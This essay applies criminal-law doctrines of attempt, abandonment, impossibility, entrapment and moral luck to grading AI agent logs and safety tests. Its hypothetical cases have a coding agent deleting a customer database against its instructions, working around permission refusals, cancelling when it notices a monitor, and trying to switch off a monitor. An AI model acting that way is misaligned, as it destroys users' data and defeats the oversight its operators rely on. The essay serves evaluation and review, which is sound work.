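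| Step | Last act | Dangerous proximity | Unequivocal conduct | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan | No | No | No | No | No |
| Searches for credentials | No | No | No | Yes, if its task did not need them | Probably not |
| Tests the boundary | No | Arguable | No | Probably | Arguable |
| Issues the command | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
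| Tries another route | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The refusal has no row because it is the server's response, and the agent's attempt had already begun. The answers for the command assume that the agent did not expect a confirmation prompt. If it did expect one, mainly the last-act answer would change.

The largest disagreement is over the search for credentials. At that point the agent is in roughly Rizzo's position, since it has a target but has not yet found a way to reach it. A monitor that ended the session there would have stopped an attempt under the Model Penal Code, but only preparation under Crane's test. The corroboration requirement matters a lot at this stage because agents also look for credentials during ordinary work. The search is weak evidence unless the plan names the database and the permitted task did not call for that level of access.

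Testing the boundary is harder to classify. Watkins stressed that Campbell had not even reached the place where he could commit the robbery. An agent that has just deleted a table on the right server has already reached the equivalent place, and its credentials work. But engineers also test permissions for good reasons, so the act alone would not satisfy the unequivocality test.

Trying another route after a refusal is strong evidence that the refusal did not change the agent's aim. It is weaker evidence that the agent understood the refusal as a prohibition, because coding agents are supposed to work around errors, and "permission denied" can look like an ordinary error. The reviewer would need to check whether the agent's reasoning treated the refusal as a fault to fix or as a prohibition to evade.

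The substantial-step test seems the most useful of the five for sorting agent logs. A last-act test would exclude everything before the command, when a monitor has the best chance to intervene. A test based on plans alone would flag agents that list a bad option and reject it. The substantial-step test applies early but still requires an action that fits the plan.

Some US courts, including those in Washington, use another test, which Lumen Learning calls probable desistance. Under this test, a person has committed an attempt once they would probably have carried on unless something outside them intervened. Whether a person would have carried on is largely guesswork, but a reviewer could estimate it for an agent by resampling.

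### Withdrawn, blocked or refused

In case B, a monitor blocks the deletion at the last moment, and in case E, the agent withdraws the command before it takes effect. Both agents have made an attempt once the command goes out, and under English law the withdrawal in E does not change that. Under the Model Penal Code and in Germany, only the agent in E could have a defence, because only that agent acted to save the data. If the agent expected the command to run without further action, German law would require it to cancel the command, as it did, and not merely to stop acting.

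Whether the defence succeeds depends on why the agent cancelled. If it reread its instructions and concluded that the database was off limits, its withdrawal would qualify under both systems. If it cancelled because it noticed a monitor in the process list, the defence would fail under the Code and probably in a German court too. Cancelling in order to try again after the nightly audit, or to delete a different live database, only postpones the deletion or changes its target.

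The agent might instead cancel because it calculates that the deletion would save very little money. No obstacle forced that decision, so German law would probably accept it. The Washington draft probably would not, since the agent has not rejected the idea of deleting customer data. A reviewer should probably side with the Washington draft, because the same agent might go ahead when the saving is larger.

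Abandonment also covers only what the person has not yet done. The Claude model that broke into a company's application and then stopped could have abandoned whatever it still planned to do there, but not the break-in, which it had already completed.

An agent that stops after a refusal may not have abandoned its attempt. In case C, the server refuses the command because the agent's credentials never allowed deletion. If the agent knows of no other way to delete the data and ends the session, it is like the burglar in Krebs's example who breaks into a house and finds it empty. German law treats that as a failed attempt, from which nobody can withdraw. The Model Penal Code leads to the same result, because the refusal made the crime more difficult and the agent stopped for that reason.

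The answer may change if the agent knows about another route. Suppose it has already seen an administrator's access token in a configuration file and leaves it alone. Krebs discusses a close human parallel, in which a man misses with his only bullet, realises he could still strangle his victim, and chooses not to. German courts used to look at what he had originally planned. If he had considered only the gun, his attempt had failed and he could no longer withdraw. If he had also planned a second method, he could still withdraw by not using it. This favoured the more thorough planner, who was probably more dangerous. More recently, courts have looked at what the man believed after his last act, so he has withdrawn if he knew he could still kill and chose not to.

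Under the newer German approach, the agent that leaves the token alone has abandoned its attempt if the choice was its own. Under the Washington draft, it would have to show that the refusal played no part in its decision, which would be hard right after an error message. A log that ends at "permission denied" looks the same whether or not the agent chose to leave the token alone, so the reviewer has to look earlier in the log for signs that the agent had read the configuration file and understood what the token could do.

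## Does it matter that the attempt could never have succeeded?

In case C, the agent's command to delete the customer database could not have worked, because its credentials did not allow deletion. A lawyer defending a human in that position might argue that nobody can attempt the impossible. Courts in New York and England once accepted versions of this argument, but legislators in both places have since abolished almost all of this defense.

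### An empty pocket and a stuffed deer

American courts traditionally distinguished factual from legal impossibility. In factual impossibility, a circumstance the person doesn't know about prevents the crime they intend, and this was no defence. In legal impossibility, the person could do everything they intended and still commit no crime, and this was a complete defence.

The standard example of factual impossibility is a thief who reaches into an empty pocket. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran* describes an 1890 case in which a police officer in a Manhattan market saw a man put his hand into a woman's pocket and take it out empty. The woman disappeared into the crowd. New York's highest court held that a man could be guilty of attempted grand larceny even if the pocket was empty.

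In a clear case of legal impossibility, a traveller hides cheese from customs because she wrongly thinks the law bans it. She has broken no actual law, and punishing her would let people create new offences by misunderstanding the existing ones.

The disputed cases lie in between, where the person is wrong about a fact that decides whether the act is a crime. The New York Court of Appeals' *People v Dlugash* (1977) describes two Missouri decisions that are hard to reconcile. Hunters who shot at a stuffed deer out of season, thinking it was alive, had not attempted an offence, because shooting a stuffed deer is legal. But a man who fired into the room where his target usually slept, hitting the pillow with one bullet, was guilty of attempted murder even though the target was sleeping elsewhere. Shooting a pillow isn't murder either, so under the reasoning in the deer case he would have been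 acquitted too.

### Stolen cloth and a man who may have been dead

Samuel Jaffe had repeatedly bought goods that an employee stole from a New York dry goods firm. In 1902, the employee stole a roll of cloth for him, but the firm found out and recovered it. The employee then delivered the cloth to Jaffe under an arrangement made at police headquarters, and the police arrested Jaffe after he had paid about half its value. Because the owners had regained control of the cloth before the delivery, it was no longer legally stolen when Jaffe received it.

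In *People v Jaffe* (1906), the New York Court of Appeals overturned Jaffe's conviction for attempting to receive stolen goods. The offence required him to know that the goods were stolen, and the majority reasoned that nobody can know something that isn't true. It said that a pickpocket would commit a crime by completing the act he had in mind, while Jaffe's purchase would have been lawful even when complete. It compared him to a man who votes believing he is 20, and therefore too young, when he is over 21.

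The majority's distinction between Jaffe and the pickpocket depends on how they described each plan. They used the true facts to describe Jaffe's plan, as one to buy cloth that was not stolen. Described in the same way, the pickpocket's plan was to put his hand into an empty pocket, which is not theft.

The Model Penal Code avoids this problem by judging people on the facts as they believed them to be. According to Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person who has the state of mind that the crime requires is guilty of an attempt in any of three situations:

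- They purposely do something that would be the crime if the circumstances were as they believe. This covers Jaffe.
- The crime requires a result, such as a death, and they act in order to cause it or in the belief that they will cause it without doing anything more. This covers the man who shot the pillow.
- They purposely take a substantial step towards the crime, again judged by the circumstances as they believe them to be.

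The traveller with the cheese is still not guilty, because bringing in cheese would be legal even if every fact were as she believed. The drafters wanted to measure how dangerous a person was, and they thought what the person had in mind was a better guide than facts the person didn't know. New York adopted most of their rule in 1967. Its highest court first applied the new statute to Melvin Dlugash.

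Dlugash told police that he, Joe Bush and Michael Geller had spent a night in December 1973 drinking, and that Bush shot Geller in an argument over rent. Two to five minutes later, Dlugash fired about five shots into Geller's head. None of the medical witnesses could say for certain whether Geller was still alive by then, so the murder conviction could not stand. The New York Court of Appeals held that Dlugash could still be guilty of attempted murder if he had believed Geller was alive.

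Dlugash said that Geller already looked dead. The court decided that the jury did not have to believe him, because he had fired into Geller's face from very close range, helped Bush dispose of the guns and at first lied to the police. In *People v Dlugash* (1977), the New York Appellate Division then reduced his conviction to attempted murder.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the court suggested. A man who had watched his friend commit murder and then knowingly shot the corpse would also have had reasons to hide the guns and lie. The shots are better evidence, since few people would shoot someone in the head five times if they were sure he was dead.

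### How England reversed itself in a year

In 1971, English police stopped an overloaded van full of stolen corned beef, hid two officers inside and let it continue to London as a decoy. Roger Smith met the van at a motorway service area and helped dispose of the load. In *Haughton -v- Smith* (1973), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that he had not attempted to handle stolen goods. The prosecution had conceded that the beef stopped being stolen once the police took control of it. The police had therefore weakened the case against Smith by recovering the goods before they caught him, as in Jaffe's case.

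Parliament changed the rule with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under section 1, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the full offence impossible. The court judges the person's intention as if the facts had been what the person believed.

Even so, in *Anderton v Ryan*, decided on 9 May 1985, the Law Lords held that Mrs Ryan was not guilty after she bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, though there was no evidence that it was. Lord Bridge, in the majority, thought her purchase was "objectively innocent". He worried that the Act would also make a man guilty if he took his own umbrella from a stand, believing it was someone else's. The Law Commission had considered both the umbrella and a buyer who wrongly thinks cheap goods are stolen in its 1980 report. It accepted that both people would in theory be guilty, but thought it unrealistic to expect a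 prosecution like the one Mrs Ryan later faced.

The House of Lords' *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986) overruled that decision about a year later. Shivpuri had agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and distribute them for £1,000. He admitted believing that the packages contained heroin or cannabis, but they contained snuff or similar harmless plant matter. Lord Bridge, who wrote the main speech, concluded that his own earlier reasoning was wrong, because any attempt that fails to produce an offence is "objectively innocent" if the court ignores what the person intended. In his example, a man who stabs a bolster (a long pillow) attempts murder if he believes it is his enemy and intends to kill him, but does nothing wrong if he knows it is his own bolster.

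*The Lords and Impossible Attempts, or Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (1986), by Glanville Williams, attacked the earlier decision. Lord Bridge called its language "not conspicuous for its moderation" but acknowledged the force of its criticism.

### Should the conduct itself look criminal?

Both the Model Penal Code and the 1981 Act side with the subjectivists on impossibility. Objectivists reply that the conduct itself should show either danger to somebody or a criminal purpose that an observer could recognise. Otherwise, they argue, the state is punishing thoughts. Spjut, in *When Is an Attempt to Commit an Impossible Crime a Criminal Act?* (1987), says this debate confuses two questions: whether a doomed effort endangers anything the law protects, and when the law should punish an effort to commit a crime, whether or not it could have succeeded. Someone could accept that Shivpuri's snuff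 endangered nobody and still think he deserved punishment.

A US federal appeals court took the objectivist view in a drugs case. An undercover agent arranged to buy a pound of heroin from Martin Oviedo. Oviedo delivered a powder that passed a field test, but a laboratory identified it as procaine, which was not a controlled drug. He testified that he had known this and was cheating the buyer, but the jury did not believe him.

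In *United States v. Oviedo* (1976), the Fifth Circuit accepted the jury's finding that Oviedo believed he was selling heroin, but overturned his conviction. It required acts that mark the conduct as criminal without relying on the person's state of mind, and that are "unique rather than so commonplace" that people who aren't breaking the law do the same. Someone who sells real heroin probably knows what it is, so the drug itself is evidence of what the seller believed. If the powder is harmless, the jury doesn't have that evidence and is more likely to be wrong.

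The risk of error is real, but this test excludes useful evidence. Investigators had found another two pounds of similar powder hidden in Oviedo's television, and he would have had less reason to hide it if he had known it was legal. In a later case, a man tried to buy crack cocaine from someone who was cooperating with the authorities and had no drugs. The Fifth Circuit said his impossibility argument had no merit.

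The legal theorist George Fletcher proposed a different limit in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978). His test is whether knowing the truth would have given the person a reason to stop. A pickpocket who knew the pocket was empty would not reach into it. Mrs Ryan would presumably have been glad to learn that her cheap recorder was not stolen, so the theft was no part of what she was trying to achieve. The philosopher Antony Duff, who also takes an objectivist view, argued that a criminal attempt should be an attack on something the law protects. Reaching into an empty pocket could plausibly meet that standard, but a plan with no connection to reality would not.

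In *Shivpuri*, Lord Bridge considered an argument close to Fletcher's, that guilt should depend on a person's "dominant intention". He doubted that a judge could explain the test to a jury. He also pointed out that if the recorder really had been stolen and Mrs Ryan had known it, wanting it only because it was cheap would have been no defence.

### Voodoo dolls and slingshots

A rule that judges people on the facts as they believed them to be also covers people with absurd beliefs. Suppose a woman pushes a needle into a doll, convinced that this will give her husband a fatal stroke. She intends to kill him and has done everything she believes necessary.

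In *Der irreale Versuch* (2013), Satzger tests German law with a similar example, in which a man who is tired of aircraft noise fires a slingshot at a passing plane. Under section 23(3) of the German Criminal Code, a court may reduce the penalty or impose none if someone fails to realise, through gross ignorance, that their target or method meant the attempt could never have worked.

Most German lawyers think that the voodoo attempt is not a crime, so section 23(3) does not apply to it. Satzger finds their reasons unconvincing. The most common reason is that the woman merely wishes for her husband's death and does not intend it, but she wants him dead as much as a strangler would. Superstition is also hard to separate from ignorance. If the man under the flight path waved a magic wand at the plane, his attempt would no longer be punishable, although the slingshot could not have harmed the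 plane either.

The classification can also change with scientific knowledge. Satzger imagines a man in the early 19th century who sews pebbles containing uranium into his enemy's pillow because a magician told him they cause illness. The pebbles emit too little radiation to hurt anyone. His plan would have looked like magic at the time, but today it would look like a mistake about the dose.

German lawyers mostly justify punishing attempts by the person's hostile intention together with the conduct's effect on public confidence in the law. An observer would be alarmed by a man who pulls the trigger of a gun he doesn't know is unloaded, but would smile at the woman with the doll. On that reasoning, Satzger thinks neither the doll attempt nor the slingshot attempt deserves punishment. He would apply section 23(3) to both and require courts to impose no penalty. He would also have the legislature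 follow Austria, where an attempt that could not have succeeded under any circumstances is not punishable.

Section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code applies when the conduct is so inherently unlikely to end in a crime that neither the conduct nor the person presents enough public danger to justify the normal grade. The court must then sentence for a lower grade of offence, and in extreme cases it may dismiss the prosecution. Arkansas treats a similar pair of conditions as a defence, in a provision that appears in Pocket Law's *Mitigation*. The condition about the person is important because a woman who tries to kill with a doll and fails may try again with a knife.

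An AI agent could also make a hopeless attempt, such as trying to switch off a monitor by writing a shutdown order in a folder that the monitor never reads. This method is harmless, but a more capable version of the model might have the same aim and choose a method that works. A reviewer who followed section 5.05(2) would lower the severity grade only after considering whether the agent was also harmless.

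### No permission, a fake target or a working safeguard

In *Haughton -v- Smith*, Lord Hailsham discussed a New Zealand judge, Turner, who had listed six ways in which someone who sets out to commit a crime can fail to commit it. The list is useful for agent logs because an entry such as "deletion failed" could describe most of the six.

| What happened | Agent counterpart | Attempt in Lord Hailsham's view (1973)? | Attempt in England now? |
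|---|---|---|---|
| The person changes their mind early | The agent writes a plan and drops it | No | No |
| The person changes their mind too late | The agent cancels a command it has sent (case E) | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody or something interrupts them | A monitor blocks the command (case B) | Yes, if they had gone beyond preparation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Their tools or skill are inadequate | The credentials do not allow deletion (case C) | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
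| The target is not there | The database has moved to another server | Generally no | Yes |
| They do everything they planned, but it is not the crime they believed | The agent deletes a decoy (case D) | No | Yes, if their mistake was about the facts |

In case B, the command would have worked if the monitor had not intervened, so the case is not really an example of impossibility. Subjectivists would call the agent's action an attempt because the agent intended to delete the data, and objectivists would agree because the live data was in danger. An operator might reply that its monitor blocks every such command, which would make the deletion as impossible as in case C. That depends on how reliable the monitor is. If it misses one harmful command in a hundred, the data was at risk.

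The agent in case C is like a burglar whose crowbar is too weak for the window. On the subjectivist view, if the agent believed the command would work, the attempt is as serious as in case B. If it knew that its credentials didn't allow deletion and sent the command only to confirm this, it was not attempting to delete anything.

Objectivists could disagree about case C. Those who care about danger would grade it below case B, because the command in case C could not have harmed the data. Those who care about a recognisable purpose have no reason to grade the two cases differently, since in both the agent sent the same command, naming the live database, against the same instructions.

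The decoy in case D divides subjectivists and objectivists more sharply. Under the Model Penal Code, the agent made a full attempt if it believed the customers were real, just as Dlugash did if he believed Geller was alive. An objectivist who looks for danger would say that no customer's data was at risk. The test in *Oviedo* probably wouldn't count this as an attempt either, because engineers routinely delete invented data. Without the agent's reasoning, a reviewer could not tell whether it thought the records were real or fake. An agent that recognises the decoy is in the position Oviedo claimed to be in, since he said he knew the heroin was fake.

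Fletcher's test implies that the agent in case D was not trying to delete real customer data. The agent wanted to cut the storage bill, and deleting invented customers would do that as effectively as deleting real ones, so learning the truth would give it no reason to stop. The test would give the opposite result for an agent that wanted to hurt the company, because discovering that the customers were invented would spoil its plan. A reviewer should record whether an agent was malicious or merely indifferent, but indifference is a poor reason to disregard the event, since the indifferent agent was just as willing to delete real data.

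For grading, the subjectivist rule therefore seems better for decoys, provided that the reviewer has good evidence of what the agent believed. The court in *Dlugash* compared what he said with what he did, and a reviewer can do the same. If the agent checked for recent orders, made a backup or tried to keep the deletion out of the logs, it probably thought the data was real. A passing remark in its reasoning that "this may be a test" is weaker evidence that it thought otherwise. (Case F, the reverse mistake, needs a different account of fault.)

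An agent makes the same kind of mistake as the traveller with the cheese when it deletes a file that it wrongly thinks is off limits. Criminal law doesn't punish such mistakes because no actual rule forbids the act. A reviewer can still take the mistake into account, because an agent that knowingly breaks what it thinks is a rule may also break a real one.

### Stings, entrapment and tests that tempt a model

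Many police stings depend on a crime that cannot succeed, such as hiring a killer who is really an informant or buying drugs that are really soap powder. Under the older cases, police who recovered stolen goods before setting a trap could defeat their own prosecution, but the modern rule prevents this. In a 2020 murder-for-hire case, which the legal research company Alexi quotes, New York's highest court held that it made no difference that the informant never intended to kill anyone, because the attempt depended on what the defendant had done.

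Safety tests with simulated targets need a similar rule. Testers cannot responsibly give an agent access to real customer data just to find out whether the agent would delete it. If deleting a fake database could never count as an attempt, the tests could not detect attempts.

Another risk of stings is that the police may cause crimes that would not otherwise have happened. Entrapment law addresses this in several ways. US federal courts consider whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already predisposed to commit it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for addiction. The informant repeatedly asked Sherman to find him drugs, and Sherman eventually gave in. The Supreme Court held that this was entrapment.

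The Model Penal Code's entrapment defence focuses on how the police behaved. It applies if they lie to convince someone that an illegal act is legal, or if their methods create a substantial risk that people who were not ready to commit the offence will commit it. In England, entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can stop the trial. The House of Lords held in *R v Looseley* (2001) that a useful guide is whether the police did more than offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime.

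These rules suggest distinctions for tests of AI agents. Suppose testers set up case D on purpose, with the same task and instructions and a decoy database within the agent's reach:

- If they do nothing more, they have offered an ordinary opportunity. An agent that deletes the decoy in the belief that it is real has made an attempt that deserves the same severity grade as one in normal use.
- If they remove every other way to save money and keep telling the agent that failure will ruin the company, they have applied pressure. A deletion is evidence of what the agent does under that pressure, but weaker evidence of what it would do without it.
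- If they send a message from a supposed manager approving the deletion, they have given false permission. An agent that reasonably believes the message has not knowingly broken its instructions. The test may still show that it trusts such messages too easily.

The comparison with entrapment has limits. Entrapment rules protect people from unfair treatment by the state and can lead to an acquittal even when the defendant plainly committed the act. A severity grade does not punish the agent, so a reviewer has less reason to discard the result. Testers also have good reason to pressure the agent, because careless users and attackers will do the same.

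In California, developers don't have to report some deceptive behaviour if an evaluation was designed to elicit it. A company can still keep the result for its own review and record what the testers did to produce it. Courts have to infer predisposition from a defendant's past and from how readily they agreed to commit the crime, but testers can repeat the task with the same model without the threats and see whether it still deletes the database.

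## Should luck in the outcome change how much someone is blamed?

In England and New York, a pickpocket can now be convicted even if the pocket was empty, but many legal systems still give shorter sentences to criminals who fail through bad luck. Whether they should depends partly on whether a person who fails by luck deserves less blame than one who succeeds.

### The control principle and four kinds of luck

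Most of the debate starts from the control principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It implies that we should judge two people equally if they differ only in ways that neither controls.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples to support the principle that people should be blamed only for what they can control. In the first, a woman steps on your toes, but you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her. In the second, two drivers carefully follow the rules of the road, but a dog runs out in front of one of them and is killed. Few people would think worse of that driver than of the other.

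The same people usually violate the principle by blaming the killer more than the other would-be murderer, although neither shooter controlled whether the victim stumbled. So either the principle or the ordinary judgement is wrong.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel began the modern debate with a pair of papers in the 1970s. Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

- Outcome luck is luck in how an action turns out. It affects careless people as well as murderers. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, but only one of them has a child in the way.
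- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis in the 1930s might have led a blameless life if an employer had moved them to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in a person's character, which depends heavily on genes and upbringing.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. Nagel regarded this as the old problem of free will.

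An AI agent has rough counterparts to the first three. It doesn't control whether a monitor catches its command, whether its task ever puts a customer database within reach, or how its developers trained it. (The developers do control the training, which is one reason to direct blame at them.)

Nagel saw that the control principle is hard to limit to outcomes. If we stop blaming people for outcomes because they don't fully control them, we seem to have the same reason to stop blaming them for their circumstances, their character and finally their choices. What we can legitimately judge then shrinks to what he called "an extensionless point". Anyone who wants to exclude outcome luck but keep blame has to explain why the principle applies to outcomes but not to everything else we don't fully control.

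Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what people feel about harm they caused through no fault of their own. A lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault will feel something that a bystander would not, and he may want to make amends. We would think it strange if he felt no more than a bystander, even though we don't blame him.

Some opponents of outcome luck try to explain away the ordinary judgement that a driver who hits a child is more to blame than an equally careless driver who doesn't. Susan Wolf, for example, describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for what one's actions cause, beyond what justice requires. We expect more of this from the driver who hit the child, and we may confuse that expectation with a belief that he is more to blame. Her critics reply that this explanation is incomplete, because people judge the unlucky driver more harshly themselves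 as well as wanting him to take it harder.

### Responsible for more, or more to blame?

Michael Zimmerman, who is sceptical that luck should affect blame, separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how much blame the person deserves). On his view, the killer is responsible for a death and the shooter who missed is not, but both deserve the same amount of blame. He applies the control principle only to the degree of responsibility.

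This explains much of what people want to say about the shooters. Only one of them killed somebody, and a family is grieving because of him. Similarly, only the agent whose deletion command runs (case A) has destroyed a database, but that does not make the choice of the agent whose command a monitor blocks (case B) any better.

Zimmerman then accepts nearly everything the control principle implies. Suppose that George kills Henry over an insult, while Georg, who is deaf, doesn't hear Henrik's insult and so never attacks him. Zimmerman holds that if Georg would freely have killed Henrik had he heard the insult, he is as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing he is responsible for. This is hard to accept in a case like Nathan Hanna's, in which Jenny grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if a Nazi-like regime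 took over, but Hanna does not think she is as culpable as someone who did collaborate.

Another objection is that there may be no fact about what Georg would have done. This is less of a problem for an AI model, because testers can put it in the other situation many times and count what it does. They would learn how likely the model is to act badly, but this wouldn't show that it deserves blame for something it hasn't done.

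The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan also think that results make no difference to blame, but they do not base this on control. According to Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, they think that nobody has shown why results should matter, and that making the law depend on results creates unsolvable problems about causation. Their ideal criminal code would have no separate crime of murder and would punish people for trying to kill or for recklessly risking a death, whether or not anyone died.

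In Alexander and Ferzan's best-known example, a gang straps a kidnapped man to a chair with a rifle pointing at his heart. The rifle holds 19 blanks and one live round in an unknown order. To join the gang, 20 recruits who don't know each other each pull the trigger once, and the man dies. Nobody can tell who fired the live round. Alexander and Ferzan argue that whoever fired it is no more culpable than the other 19, because all of them took the same chance with the man's life.

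Lamond has a good reply. The recruits all joined a plan that was practically certain to kill the man, so they share responsibility for his death even though only one of them fired the bullet. To remove this complication, suppose that each recruit, unaware of the others, shoots at a different prisoner with a one-in-twenty chance of firing a live round, and one prisoner dies. People who think luck in the outcome affects blame will blame the recruit who killed him more than the rest, and people who don't will blame all the recruits equally, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

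In a more original argument from 2024, Matthew Talbert imagines two assassins who shoot a man at the same time. In one version either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert points out that it would be odd to blame the assassins more or less because we had come to prefer a different theory of causation. He concludes that if the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect blame, the outcome doesn't either. A defender of outcome luck could answer that it matters whether a person caused the death at all, even if it doesn't matter how much they contributed.

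David Enoch compares blame with judgements of rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who will take the last shot of a tied game, we can assess the choice by what the coach knew about the players, without waiting to see whether the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we should assess moral choices in the same way, partly because how well somebody chose predicts their future behaviour better than the outcome does. That reason applies to AI agents too, whether or not they deserve blame.

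### Why results might count

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that causing harm makes people more blameworthy, because this best explains how we react. He says we resent people who cause harm more than people who try and fail, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. He adds that when we face a serious decision, we think its consequences affect how right or wrong it is.

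He also thinks the control principle relies on a strange idea of control. Suppose one gunman hits his target, while a freak wind deflects an identical shot by another. We wouldn't ordinarily say that the first gunman killed by luck, because nothing unusual happened. That gunman controlled what he did, though he had no power over the wind. Lamond makes the related point that lacking total control over a result is different from having no control over it. The gunman could have kept the victim alive by not firing.

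This is a good reason to hold the gunman responsible for the death, and Zimmerman could accept all of it. But it does not show that he deserves more blame than the gunman whose bullet the wind deflected.

Robert Hartman argues that luck in the outcome can affect blame, using the example of three people with the same plan to kill. Sneezy sneezes because of an allergy and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her target. Hartman says that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only the allergy separates them. He argues that if luck before the shot can affect blame, luck after it should be able to as well, so Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

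The first comparison is doubtful. Sneezy had settled on murder and was trying to carry it out, so many people would blame her as much as Off-Target. We more readily accept that luck affects blame in Nagel's example of the person who moved to Argentina, but that person never planned to do anything wrong, so the example is much less like the two shooters. Eduardo Rivera-López offers a principled limit, accepting moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible at all without it. This would rule out luck in results, because we can judge people apart from their results but not apart from their circumstances.

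Another defence of letting outcomes affect blame is that killing someone and trying to kill someone are different actions. Describing a killer only as someone who tried to kill leaves out the worst part of what they did. Lamond counts Antony Duff among those who take this side. It fits Duff's view of a criminal attempt as an attack on something the law protects, because an attack is a completed wrong only if it reaches its victim.

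Zipursky (2008), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, gives an account of this kind. One dimension of responsibility is how far an act expresses the person's faults, and the other is whether an event counts as something the person did. The two shooters are equal on the first dimension but differ on the second, and Zipursky argues that blame depends on both.

The account works best for the law of compensation. A careless driver who hits nobody owes no damages, and that seems right, because there is no injured person with a claim against him. It is less clear that blame should work the same way. Damages are paid for an injury, but people are usually blamed for a fault, and the lucky driver is as much at fault as a careless driver who hits someone. Zipursky also recognises a gap between blame and sentencing. Even if the killer is liable to heavier punishment,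 a prosecutor or judge still needs a reason to impose it.

### Culpable for more, but not more culpable

The recent exchange between Andrew Simester and Grant Lamond brings these arguments closer together. In *Fundamentals of Criminal Law*, Simester argues that the law is right to convict the killer of murder and the other shooter only of attempted murder, because the labels describe what each did. But he thinks that, although the killer is culpable for more, the two are equally blameworthy and, other things being equal, deserve the same punishment.

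Simester reaches much the same conclusion as Zimmerman by another route. He agrees with Moore that the argument from control fails. In his view, the amount of blame depends only on how badly a person responded to the reasons against acting, which is settled once they act. For example, what happens to a bullet after it is fired can't make the shooter's reasoning better or worse.

He supports this with examples of praise. Diane gives a charity a painting she thinks is worth $5,000, and it turns out to be worth far more. That doesn't make her more generous. Lamond objects that Diane didn't know the painting might be so valuable, whereas a reckless driver knows that somebody might die. He changes the example so that she knows an expert has linked the painting to a more important artist, which could make it worth $50,000. If it then sells for that much, he thinks she deserves more praise than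 if it had sold for $5,000. Readers may not share this judgement, since the charity would have more to thank her for but need not think better of her.

Lamond rejects one tempting argument for outcome luck. A reckless killer has both endangered a life and ended it, so it might seem that he has committed two wrongs while the lucky driver committed one. But this counts the same action against the same victim twice. His own argument concerns people who knowingly take a risk:

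1. A driver knows that speeding through a town could kill someone, and that this is why it is wrong.
2. The driver also knows that killing someone would be a worse wrong than speeding.
3. By speeding anyway, without any excuse, the driver accepts the risk of committing the worse wrong.
4. If somebody dies, the driver is therefore more blameworthy than if nobody had.

The driver chose to gamble, so he is not a mere bystander to bad luck. Lamond adds that, on Simester's view, the driver could console himself with the odd thought that if he does kill someone, he will be no more to blame than he already is.

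The argument's last step has two problems. The driver who gets home safely accepted the same risk, so accepting it can't explain why he deserves less blame. The step also assumes that blame rises with the seriousness of the resulting wrong, which Simester denies. The consoling thought offers little comfort, because it is true only if the driver is already as blameworthy as he would be after a death.

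Lamond accepts that the argument is weaker for attempts. Our duty not to try to kill is equally strict whether the chance of success is one in a hundred or much higher, so it may be fair to judge people who try to kill by what they were trying to bring about. If he is right, outcomes matter most when someone was reckless. The result would then matter more in case F, where the agent deleted live data by mistake, than in comparing the completed deletion in case A with the blocked one in case B. This holds only if the agent in F had noticed the risk.

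### Kadish's moon and Lewis's lottery

Some scholars have tried to justify punishing failed attempts more lightly without claiming that offenders who fail are less blameworthy. Sanford Kadish, a leading American scholar of criminal law, concluded in 1994 that there is no such justification. He compared the rule to an imaginary one that tied punishment to the phases of the moon, which have nothing to do with what an offender deserves. He thought the weight the law gives to harm was also indefensible.

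Kadish allowed that a legislature might reasonably adopt the moon rule if people insisted on it, because a government sometimes has to respect irrational beliefs to keep public support. That would justify the legislature's decision to adopt the rule, but not the rule itself.

The philosopher David Lewis asked the same question in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious, try equally hard and have no excuse, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Lewis could not easily find a reason to be lenient to Dum, so he considered whether the law might be running a lottery for punishment.

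Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a set of class notes, divides his argument into two parts. First, it would be fair to punish equally guilty people by an open lottery, because each would face the same risk. Second, the existing system already amounts to one. Rock (2012), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance Leaves Something Out*, quotes his description of it as a "disguised form of a penal lottery". According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), it works in three steps:

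1. The criminal enters the lottery by making the attempt, for instance by pulling the trigger.
2. Chance determines whether the bullet hits, much as it determines where a roulette ball lands.
3. The punishment depends on the draw. A criminal whose shot hits gets the heavier penalty, and one whose shot misses gets the lighter one.

Suppose murder carries 30 years in prison and attempted murder ten, and that Dee and Dum each have a 60 per cent chance of hitting their target. When they fire, each faces a 60 per cent chance of 30 years and a 40 per cent chance of ten, or 22 years on average. Dee hits and serves 30 years, while Dum misses and serves ten, although both faced the same odds when they fired. A court could do the same thing openly by convicting both of the same offence and drawing each sentence at random with those odds.

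The lottery answers the complaint that the law treats equally guilty people unequally, at least if equal treatment means equal exposure to risk. A student at Pomona College objected that the loser still suffers more than an equally guilty winner. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks people should get the punishment they deserve, because a person's punishment is the sentence they serve rather than their risk of receiving it.

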